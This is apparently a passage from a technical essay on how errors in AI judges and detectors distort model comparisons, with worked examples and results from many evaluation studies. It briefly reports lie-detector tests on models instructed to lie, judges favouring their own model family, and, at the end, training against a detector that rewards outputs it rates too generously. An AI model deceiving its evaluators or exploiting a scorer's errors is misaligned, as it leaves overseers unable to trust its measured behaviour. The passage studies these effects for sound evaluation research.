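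The cost exception matters for detectors because a model has to generate every additional output. Suppose all the toxicity detector's mistakes were random, so that rerunning it could correct them. Voting with three verdicts per reply would then reduce the requirement from 2,630 replies per model to about 1,140, but increase the number of verdicts to 3,420. This would be cheaper if generating a reply cost more than about half as much as judging it, which could easily be true for a coding agent that works for hours.

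But such a detector would change its verdict on about 19% of A's replies when rerun, far more than the 2–9% in *Jagged Judges*. A judge that changes only 2–9% of its verdicts will repeat most of its mistakes on every run, and voting cannot correct those. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay marking, found that for nine of twelve judges a single score was reliable by the usual standard. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats but hardly changed how strict the judges were. The audit concludes that repeating the scoring makes a biased estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

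### How large each component is

Messing measured the components on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses from four models and a panel of three AI judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Repeat noise contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt. Using five prompts and repeating every verdict eight times would raise the cost to 120 times that of a single judge and prompt, but reduce the error by only a further 5%.

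Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of judge accounted for an even larger share of the variance in a model's average score on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with answers scored from 1 to 10. Five models answered the questions and served as judges. With one answer per question and one judge, the share was over 94%. For GPT-5.2, changing the judge typically moved the average by about 0.6 points, while all random noise combined moved it by about 0.13.

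These percentages exaggerate the danger to a ranking, because strictness that is the same for every model cancels out when they are compared. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners, separates errors that change the order of the items from errors that only move the whole scale. Strictness that differs from one model to another harms a comparison, because it can make the ranking depend on the judge. Messing's analysis does not isolate these differences in strictness. The tutorial also warns that agreement between reruns supports conclusions only about the same judge and prompt.

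Random noise alone leaves many near ties unresolved. Averaged over all five judges, Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.75 on MT-Bench and GPT-5.2 scored 8.72. Given the noise that Zhu and colleagues measured, an evaluator with one judge and one answer per question would need roughly 20,000 questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Even if pairing removed all the variation in difficulty between questions, the evaluator would still need about 11,000. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times on 200 items per task and found that the resulting uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. It recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

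## Error rates that differ from model to model

A detector's mistakes cancel only if its error is constant. If its sensitivity or false-positive rate differs between the models, it has *differential error*, and subtracting one flagged rate from the other no longer removes the mistakes. Giving each model its own error rates and collecting terms turns the difference into

> flagged rate of A − flagged rate of B
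> = J on A × (true rate of A − true rate of B)
> + (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) × true rate of B
> + (false-positive rate on A − false-positive rate on B) × (1 − true rate of B)

The top line is the true gap, shrunk by J as before. The two lines below it are spurious, and they would remain even if A and B were equally toxic. The ranking reverses when their sum favours the worse model and is larger than the shrunken true gap. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) uses the same decomposition to compare successive versions of coding agents.

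### How little reverses a close ranking

In the running example A has a true rate of 10% and B of 6%, and the toxicity detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% on both. Changing one or two of those error rates puts B above A:

| Change | Flagged rate of A | Flagged rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| Sensitivity on A falls to 50% | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| False-positive rate on B rises to 14% | 17.0% | 18.0% |
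| Sensitivity on A falls to 70% and false-positive rate on B rises to 12% | 16.0% | 16.1% |

As shown earlier, the two models' flagged rates become equal if the false-positive rate on B rises by only 3 points. Sensitivity on A has to fall by 28 points, to 52%, to have the same effect, because it applies to far fewer replies. B writes 94 harmless replies in every hundred, so each extra point of false-positive rate adds 0.94 points to its flagged rate. A writes 10 toxic replies in every hundred, so each lost point of sensitivity lowers its flagged rate by only 0.1 points.

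When a judge grades strong models for correctness, most answers are right, so differences in how often it accepts each model's right answers matter most. If two models are both about 90% accurate, a 5-point difference in how often the judge accepts their right answers creates a spurious gap of 4.5 points, while a 5-point difference in how often it accepts their wrong answers creates a gap of only half a point. If both models were 50% accurate, the two differences would matter equally.

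### Why the same judge, or equal accuracy, is not enough

Chouldechova and colleagues make the general case against relying on a shared judge in safety testing. The evaluator wants to know how often each system's responses meet a stated criterion of harm, and the judge's labels are only evidence of that. They argue that comparing two systems by those labels is sound if the criterion means the same thing for both and the labels measure it validly for both. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't establish that its labels are valid for both.

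An evaluator might hope to settle the matter by checking that the judge is equally accurate on both systems. The opening section's example of two equally compliant systems that score 46% and 60% rules this out. Counting the mistakes in 100 responses from each system shows why:

| | Truly harmful | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Total mistakes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 50 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 46 |
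| Second system | 50 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 60 |

Accuracy counts misses and false alarms together, but in the flagged rate they offset each other. If a judge is 80% accurate, the flagged rate can therefore be up to 20 points above or below the true rate. For a system with a true rate of 50%, the judge would flag 30% of responses if all its mistakes were misses and 70% if they were all false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues add that equal AUC, a measure of how well a judge's scores separate harmful from harmless responses across all thresholds, is not enough for comparing systems either. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system, which they say studies in this field rarely do.

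*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined whether an automatic scorer's error rates varied with the wording of the prompt. The study compared prompts rather than models, but the algebra is the same. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and the scorer decided whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Across all 288 replies, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 against the labels of a separate AI rater, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one wording to 33.3% under another. With only 48 replies per wording, these rates are rough, and a statistical test could not rule out that they were equal.

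A larger check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. The scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims under a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than under a neutral one, while the AI rater found only 2.3 points more. The scorer therefore exaggerated the difference by 7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8).

### A different mix of obvious and subtle cases

A detector can treat identical replies identically and still have different error rates on different models. Suppose the toxicity detector catches 95% of blatant insults and 45% of veiled ones. If 70% of A's toxic replies are blatant, its sensitivity on A is 80%. If only 10% are blatant, its sensitivity on A is 50%. This is the case in which A's measured toxicity drops below B's, even though the detector and A's actual toxicity are unchanged.

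False-positive rates can vary in the same way. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies on ordinary subjects and 30% of harmless replies that discuss slurs or violence. Its overall false-positive rate is then 10% for a model if 20% of the model's harmless replies discuss slurs or violence, and 14% if 36% do. A model could therefore look more toxic than another only because it carefully discusses difficult subjects that the other refuses to discuss.

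Li tried to separate this effect from the rest of a judge's differential error. In the main dataset, 35 coding agents attempted to fix 250 real software issues. The agents all used the same program to carry out commands, but their underlying models or settings differed. AI judges decided whether each proposed patch resolved the issue, and the reference answer came from the project's tests. Li then predicted how a judge would score each agent if the judge's error rates on a given issue didn't depend on which agent wrote the patch. Across 20 pairs of successive versions, the predicted error in the measured difference averaged 3.5 percentage points, which included both the effect of the mix of issues and ordinary shrinkage. The remaining error, which did depend on which agent wrote the patch, averaged 6.4 points. The two parts often had opposite signs, so the total error averaged only 3.8 points.

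The effect of the mix is hard to predict from one kind of task to another. Judges of web-browsing agents accepted 12.4% of failed attempts at tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% of failed attempts at tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Li expected the same for code but found the reverse. A failed patch was about 40 to 50 percentage points less likely to pass if every other agent had solved the issue than if none had. So an evaluator can't assume that failures on easy tasks are more likely to be accepted.

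### Length, style and unusual phrasing

Judges tend to give longer answers better marks. In a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising clinicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after allowing for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimates a smaller effect on MT-Bench, where making an answer one standard deviation longer would turn an even contest into roughly 54 to 46 in its favour.

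Longer answers may also be more complete, so neither figure shows that the judges are wrong. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had people score more than 5,000 answers from nine models on qualities such as completeness and correctness. AI judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association almost disappeared once the analysis controlled for the human scores. Length causes differential error only to the extent that the judge rewards it more than the criterion does. In safety testing, Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that measured attack success falls as the tested model writes more, and suggest that the judge's error rates may vary with length.

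A stylistic habit can distort a comparison more. Li also had four AI judges assess two customer-service agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on τ-bench, where success depends on the final state of the company's database. On retail tasks, Claude succeeded 71.1% of the time and GPT-4o 62.0%, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 24.1). Over the whole benchmark, it recognised Claude's successes 22.8 points less often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks.

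Under the benchmark's written policy, an agent should not call a tool and talk to the customer in the same turn. Claude did so in every conversation, averaging 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4o. The database check doesn't test this rule, but GPT-6 Sol, the judge, cited it in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The prompt asked whether the agent followed the policy, so the judge was arguably right to apply the rule. Doing so made its standard stricter than the benchmark's, and this counted against Claude more than GPT-4o. The rule probably doesn't fully explain the difference in error rates, since the judge cited it in less than a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations.

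Safe answers can cause similar trouble if they are worded unexpectedly. Chouldechova and colleagues relay a report that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as compliance, while such false positives were rare on other models. They also mention a judge that counted responses containing only control markers as harmful, until the researchers filtered those responses out. This evidence is thin and includes no error rates, but even an uncommon response pattern could affect a comparison. If 5% of B's harmless replies contained a stock phrase that always set off the toxicity detector, the false-positive rate on B would rise from 10% to 14.5%, more than enough to move B above A.

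### The capability of the model being judged

Models of different strength fail in different ways, and some of those failures may be easier to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The researchers told each model either to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie, hid these instructions from the detectors, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

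Three of the four detectors were trained separately for each model, so only the fourth, an AI judge based on GPT-5.5 Pro, shows how a fixed detector performs across models. It read each transcript, including any written reasoning, and rated how likely the model was to be lying. Its balanced accuracy was 0.99 on Kimi K2.5 but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B. Its J therefore ranged from 0.98 to 0.04, with the same prompt and threshold throughout.

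If Kimi and Llama both lied in 30% of their answers and the judge never flagged an honest answer, it would flag about 29% of Kimi's answers and 2% of Llama's. An evaluator would conclude that Llama hardly ever lies. But Llama's lies could be detected, since two of the detectors trained for Llama reached 0.84.

The judge's accuracy depends on more than a model's capability. Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same score on the capability index that Cooney and colleagues used, but the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on Qwen and 0.53 on Llama. The judge was least accurate on Llama, Gemma 2 and two versions of Gemma 3. These four models do not write out a separate chain of reasoning, which the judge probably relied on to catch the others.

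With coding agents, Li found the opposite relationship. The judges became worse at telling success from failure as the agents improved, mainly because strong agents' failed patches looked more convincing. Depending on the agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted from 2% to 69% of failed patches, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted from 7.5% to 95%. On the same issues, agents with higher real success rates tended to have a larger share of their failed patches accepted, with a rank correlation of 0.82 averaged over three judges. The correlation was 0.94 in a follow-up with eight agents built on different software.

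Some of these false positives may be correct patches that the tests wrongly failed. A separate AI reviewer that saw the official fix disagreed with the tests on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. But it disagreed about as often for weak agents as for strong ones, so the test errors it could spot don't explain the trend.

This pattern favours the stronger agent, so it usually preserves the order and exaggerates the gap. All three judges rated Claude Opus 4.5 as 10 to 16 points better than Opus 4, while the tests showed an improvement of 4 points. One change of settings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost no difference to the test results (−0.4 points), but two judges scored it as a gain of 8.0 and 9.6 points. An evaluator can treat the measured gap as a minimum when the error is constant, but not when it differs between models.

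Judges that grade answers to questions may also get those questions wrong themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model in turn to grade the others' answers on the HELM benchmark. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Constant error rates also inflate low scores and deflate high ones, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that error rates differed between models. Stronger evidence is that the inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own provider or family, which are more likely to make the same mistakes.

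In Fiedler, the judge whose J was only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's biology answers had a J of 0.38 on those of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size.

### A judge's preference for its own family

When a judge is related to some of the models it compares, its errors may favour them. This bias is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall.

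Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models showed the effect, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For answers from the judge's model family, including its own, the average was 1.27 places. Telling judges which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the preference, so it does not depend on seeing a familiar name. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but gave them *lower* marks, by 0.75 on a five-point scale. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not which judges are right.

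*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to four families of open-weight models, with no judge assessing its own answers. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in that family than from the other judges. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would instead have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Adding human verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

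Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Such text was more predictable to them, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This association doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

Not every judge behaves this way. After controlling for human scores, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of other models in their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In Li's results, GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o over Claude, but GPT-5 mini, from the same company, did the opposite. Katoch and colleagues estimate a family effect for GPT-4 on MT-Bench that would turn an even contest into about 60 to 40. They give no confidence interval, and because GPT-4 supplied the judgments, it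 is hard to tell favouritism from better answers by GPT models.

An evaluator can often avoid this cause by choosing a judge unrelated to any of the models compared. Differences in length, style, capability or the mix of cases can still make the error rates differ between models.

### How large the differences must be

Defenders of single-detector comparisons can accept all of this and reply that the differences are too small to overturn a large gap. For many comparisons they are right. Keep B at a true rate of 6%, start with the toxicity detector's usual error rates on both models, and let one rate change at a time:

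| True rate of A | Measured gap with constant error | Order reverses if the false-positive rate on B exceeds | or if sensitivity on A falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.7 points | 10.7% | 70.0% |
| 10% | 2.8 points | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| 20% | 9.8 points | 20.4% | 31.0% |
| 40% | 23.8 points | 35.3% | 20.5% |

If A's true rate is 40%, the detector would have to wrongly flag more than a third of B's harmless replies to reverse the order. If A's true rate is 7%, a difference of less than one percentage point is enough, and few evaluators could rule out a difference that small.

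The table starts from true rates, which an evaluator doesn't know, so a rule based on flagged rates is more useful. Sampling noise aside, if J is positive and the gap between two models' flagged rates is larger than both the difference in sensitivity and the difference in false-positive rate, the model with the higher flagged rate also has the higher true rate. If the true rates were equal, the flagged gap would be an average of those two differences, weighted by the shares of outputs with and without the property, so it couldn't exceed the larger one. If the model with the higher flagged rate had the lower true rate, the gap would be smaller still.

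For rare properties the rule can be less strict, because sensitivity gets little weight. Suppose the evaluator is confident that both true rates are below 10%, that sensitivity differs by no more than 30 points between the models and that the false-positive rate differs by no more than 2 points. The largest spurious gap is then 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2, or 4.8 points, and any wider gap between the flagged rates has the right sign. The evaluator needs evidence other than the flagged rates to set both limits on the error rates.

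Li's results give some idea of how often the reply works in practice. The 35 coding agents had success rates from 20% to 77.6%, and over that range each judge put roughly 86–90% of all pairs in the right order. Between successive versions, the error averaged 3.8 points and never exceeded 11.6, which is too small to hide a 20-point improvement, but half of those versions differed by less than 5 points. In 11 of 60 comparisons the judge's estimate had the wrong sign, about as many as sampling noise and constant error would have produced, and none of the 11 was a statistically significant reversal of a significant difference. It was more common for the judge to report a significant improvement that the tests could not confirm, which happened in eight cases.

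Judges' measured preferences for their own answers or family also matter mainly when models score close together. In the medical study, five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, a range of 1.25 places, so the typical self-preference of 1.22 places could move a model across almost the whole range. It would not lift either Qwen model, at 6.52 and 6.99, above Claude Opus 5 at 1.89. Scores at the top of leaderboards tend to be close. Awuni and colleagues found that their 6.7-point family effect was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard based on AI judgments.

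## Repeating the comparison with another detector

An evaluator without human labels can still repeat the comparison with a second detector and see whether the models stay in the same order. This check is simplest when nobody has optimised the models against either detector. If developers have trained a model against one detector, the second must be one they never used.

### What agreement and disagreement show

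If two detectors both have constant error and a positive J, each ranks the models correctly, apart from sampling noise. If their rankings clearly differ, at least one detector fails to meet those conditions, or the two measure different properties. The disagreement doesn't show which detector is at fault, and with three or more models both rankings may be wrong.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because two detectors can be wrong in the same way. For example, the toxicity detector could wrongly rate B as more toxic than A because B's harmless replies discuss slurs more often. A second detector that also reacts to slurs would make the same mistake.

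The value of agreement therefore depends on how often the detectors are wrong together. Suppose two detectors each have an 80% chance of ranking a pair of models correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so a ranking they agree on is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 12% of the time, so a ranking they agree on is right 86% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right 80% of the time, the same as with one detector.

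With at least three models, the evaluator can also compare the sizes of the gaps. Constant error keeps the gaps in their true proportions, so two detectors that both have it should give the same proportions. The toxicity detector gives A, B and C flagged rates of 17.0%, 14.2% and 12.8%, so the first gap is twice the second. A second detector might give 10.5%, 8.3% and 7.2%, where the gaps are smaller but in the same proportion. If it gave 10.5%, 9.5% and 7.2% instead, the order would be the same, but the first gap would be less than half the second. If the batches were large enough to rule out noise, this mismatch would show that at least one detector had differential error. The check uses rates the evaluator already has, but it misses any error that distorts both detectors' rates in the same way.

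### How often detectors make the same mistakes

AI judges make many of the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had been labelled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was correct 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

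Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ between pairs,

> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Some correlation is expected because some items are harder than others, and a third of the sample came from the items on which people disagreed most. But difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

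Choosing a different kind of detector may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the two types made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The study did not establish whether the overlap came from shared training, unstated conventions in the rubrics or disagreement among the human raters.

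However, two detectors can make the same mistakes on individual outputs and still rank the models correctly. If both miss every veiled insult, and veiled insults make up the same share of each model's toxic replies, their error on those replies is constant across models and the ranking is still correct. A second detector fails as a check on the ranking when its errors favour the same models as the first one's. Kohli's figure of two effective votes applies to verdicts on single items, so it can't be converted directly into the reliability of a ranking.

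### A preregistered test against human votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested rankings directly. They fixed their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the main results. They used 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, each consisting of a user's request, two systems' answers and the user's vote for one of them. The battles covered nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Five judges from three companies judged every battle twice, once with the answers in each order. If a judge changed its pick when the order changed, Han and Kim recorded a tie.

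Han and Kim expected the judges to disagree with voters about individual battles but to rank the systems much as the voters did. Agreement on individual battles was low, as expected, with a median Cohen's kappa of only 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the rankings matched less closely than they had predicted. They had expected a median Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, above 0.8. The median was 0.67, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The judge with the highest tau reversed 2 of the 36 pairs, and the one with the lowest reversed 15, only slightly fewer than the 18 expected from a random order.

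They then tested whether a second judge makes a conclusion more trustworthy. Human votes showed a statistically significant preference in 23 of the 33 pairs. The table shows how many of those 23 pairs also had a significant preference from a judge, and how often that preference matched the voters'. The last three rows include only pairs where both judges showed a significant preference for the same system.

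| Judge | Tau with voters | Pairs with a conclusion | Conclusions matching voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | – | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | – | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | – | 8 | 7 |

The replication test used the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna, one from each company. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the voters', compared with 90% of the conclusions that two judges shared. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is 5 to 19 percentage points, but the whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree didn't improve accuracy, because both were wrong about the same pair.

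Whether the check helps depends on which judge the evaluator starts with. An evaluator who started with Luna would increase the share of correct conclusions from 50% to 88%, but would have conclusions for only 8 pairs. One who started with Haiku and used Luna as the check would discard 15 correct conclusions and keep the only wrong one. Either evaluator could infer from frequent disagreement that at least one judge was unreliable, but couldn't tell which without human labels.

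Han and Kim conclude that the choice of judge matters more than the size of the sample. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. For 8 of those pairs, that was fewer than the number of human votes needed. Opus failed to reproduce the preference reliably on 8 pairs and Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

The judges' disagreements with voters also overlapped. In the 2,351 battles where all three low-cost judges picked a winner, all three opposed the human vote 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Han and Kim caution against reading this as shared judge error, because each battle has only one vote. If one voter in seven chose the answer that most people would reject, three perfect judges would jointly oppose about 14% of the votes. This noise averages out when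 many votes are combined, and the three judges then shared only one wrong conclusion among the 23 pairs. The same caution applies to the Arena team's finding, cited by Han and Kim, that the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when twelve judges all chose the same answer.

The study covers only nine systems, so even randomly scattered disagreements could have produced each judge's tau. The benefit of replication depends entirely on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Votes record which answer users liked, which may not be the more correct one. The larger Claude models matched voters less well than Haiku did, possibly because they give more weight to correctness than to presentation, but Han and Kim did not test this.

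### When the order survives a change of judge

Other studies compare AI judges mainly with one another. Some find that each judge ranks a different model first, while others find almost the same order with every judge. Much of this difference between studies comes from the size of the gaps between models.

When Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another on MT-Bench, the winner depended on the judge. GPT-5.2 ranked itself first, Llama 3.3 70B ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, and the Gemini and Claude judges ranked Gemini 3 Flash first. But those three were nearly tied, with panel averages between 8.61 and 8.75 out of 10. Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 7.86 and 7.13, and four of the five judges ranked them in the last two places. Qwen, the exception, gave every model between 7.87 and 8.02 and tied itself with Gemini for first. Its scores hardly distinguished good answers from bad ones,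 so its disagreement with the other judges is weak evidence about the models.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Its benchmark has 820 reasoning problems, and five judges scored 53 configurations, most of them a model at a particular level of thinking effort. The rankings from different judges had an average correlation of 0.996. First place still varied by judge among three entries with close scores: GPT-5.4 Pro at its two highest thinking levels, and a group of people working with AI. GPT-5 at its medium setting, whose score was clearly separated from those of its neighbours in the ranking, came 20th with every judge.

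Wide gaps between models also kept the broad order stable in *CAREBench*, a test of how models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) report failure rates from 2% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. The broad order held when they reweighted their three judges or used one judge alone, unless that judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched human labels least well. However, three of the seven models had failure rates between 31.9% and 33.6%, and the stability of the broad order is no reason to trust the order of those three.

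Gap size does not fully explain when judges agree. Zhu and colleagues used the same five models and judges on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support, and four of the five judges ranked the models identically. The fifth, Qwen, put GPT-5.2 first instead of Claude. Claude had a large lead of half a point on a five-point scale, but all five judges also ranked GPT-5.2 above Gemini, and the panel averages for those two models differed by only 0.08. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MindEval's specific criteria leave less room for a judge to reward its own style.

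Comparisons within a single benchmark support this explanation better, because the models and judges stay the same. In *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), ten models invented alien creatures, and three judges decided whether each of ten features departed from those of animals on Earth. Written rules defined a departure, so a six-legged creature still counted as typical because it walked on legs. Each judge's ranking correlated at 0.89 to 0.99 with the ranking from the other two. The judges agreed most on locomotion (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94) and much less on sensory organs (0.42). In GIM, the judges likewise agreed most on quantitative problems and least on more subjective ones. Han and Kim's judges had only the broad question of which response better served the user's request.

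But a shared rubric can also make judges share an error. The *AlienBench* rubric counts any feature that a description omits as typical of Earth, so all three judges tend to give higher scores to models that write longer descriptions. This is deliberate, but an evaluator who wanted to measure originality separately from length could not detect the bias from the judges' agreement.

Family ties can change the winner even when judges agree about almost everything else. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, gave nine models 178 scientific requests from real users and had three judges score the results out of 10. The judges' rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's W of 0.955, where 1 means identical rankings. Two of the judges were also contestants, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided first place:

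| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score across the three judges, by 0.42 points, but it was the only judge that put itself first. After adjusting for strictness and for the other judges' opinions, Brueckner and colleagues estimate that it favoured its own work by 0.83 points, compared with 0.11 for Grok. They treat first place as unresolved, which is reasonable because the other two judges preferred Claude by small margins.

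The same kind of preference mattered less in *CAREBench*. Its judges had about 30% lower odds of flagging a response from their own family, equivalent to flagging 41% of responses instead of 50%. Adjusting for this didn't change the main order because the gaps between models were much larger. In *AlienBench*, four models came from the same company as one of the judges, and none of them fell in rank when Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen removed that judge.

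### What panels and offsets remove

The simplest bias to remove is a judge's overall strictness. Patel and colleagues estimated one offset for each of their five judges, whose average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. After they subtracted these offsets, each judge's ranking put every configuration within three ranks of its position in the joint ranking.

A constant offset cancels when one judge scores every model, so the correction matters when different judges score different models. This can happen when a leaderboard adds a new model after losing access to its original judge. The correction requires knowing each judge's offset, so a new or updated judge has to score existing answers first.

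Adjusting each judge's scores by a single constant cannot correct a preference for particular models. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored each of the eight other models lower than the other judges did, and the gap ranged from 0.37 points to 1.82 points for Claude Opus 5. Correcting for GPT-5.6 Sol's average strictness would still have left Claude well behind.

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the effect of such preferences if they point in different directions. This need not take more verdicts than using one judge. Zhu and colleagues propose CyclicJudge, which rotates the judges across answers so that each scores an equal share. They simulated evaluations on MT-Bench with five verdicts per question and counted how often the winner differed from the full panel's. This happened 51% of the time with a single judge, 27% when all five judges scored the same answer, and 20% when the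 five judges rotated over five different answers. On MindEval, where the gaps were clearer, the winner differed 20% of the time with a single judge and never with the multi-judge methods. These figures measure disagreement with the panel's average, which may itself be wrong.

A majority vote can seem more independent than it is. In *K-Bench*, two judges accepted a piece of work and one rejected it in 335 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the one rejecting it in 311 of them. In those 311 cases, the panel's verdict was that of the two more lenient judges, whose scores were also the most closely correlated.

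Panels don't reliably beat their best member either. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the voters, below the 0.89 of Haiku and Flash-Lite. On one of Kohli's three datasets, the best judge came within 0.2 percentage points of the panel, and on the other two it beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. But an evaluator without human labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel is still a sensible precaution against choosing one like Luna.

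Han and Kim's results show that averaging judges can cancel out their preferences only when the judges lean in opposite directions. They measured how much more often each judge favoured a company's systems than voters did, counting ties as half a win. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems by 25 percentage points, while Haiku and Flash-Lite scored them 10 and 11 points lower than voters did. Averaged over all five judges, the difference is 4 points. But all five scored Mistral's and Alibaba's systems lower than voters did, by between 3 and 19 points, so the average is still 12 points too low for both.

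The voters, rather than the judges, may be wrong about Mistral and Alibaba, but comparing these five judges with one another could not settle that or even reveal the difference. For a more independent check, an evaluator can look for one that does not rely on a language model's opinion, such as running the tests for a piece of code. Where no such check exists, the evaluator needs human labels, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends using them to measure each judge's errors separately for every model it scores.

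## Choosing and training models by the detector's score

Besides measuring finished models, developers use detectors to pick the highest-scoring of several answers, choose which version of a model to release, and reward a model in training for outputs that the detector approves. Premise 4 of the cancellation argument excludes these uses because they favour outputs that the detector rates too generously. The resulting error can be large even if the detector was initially unbiased.

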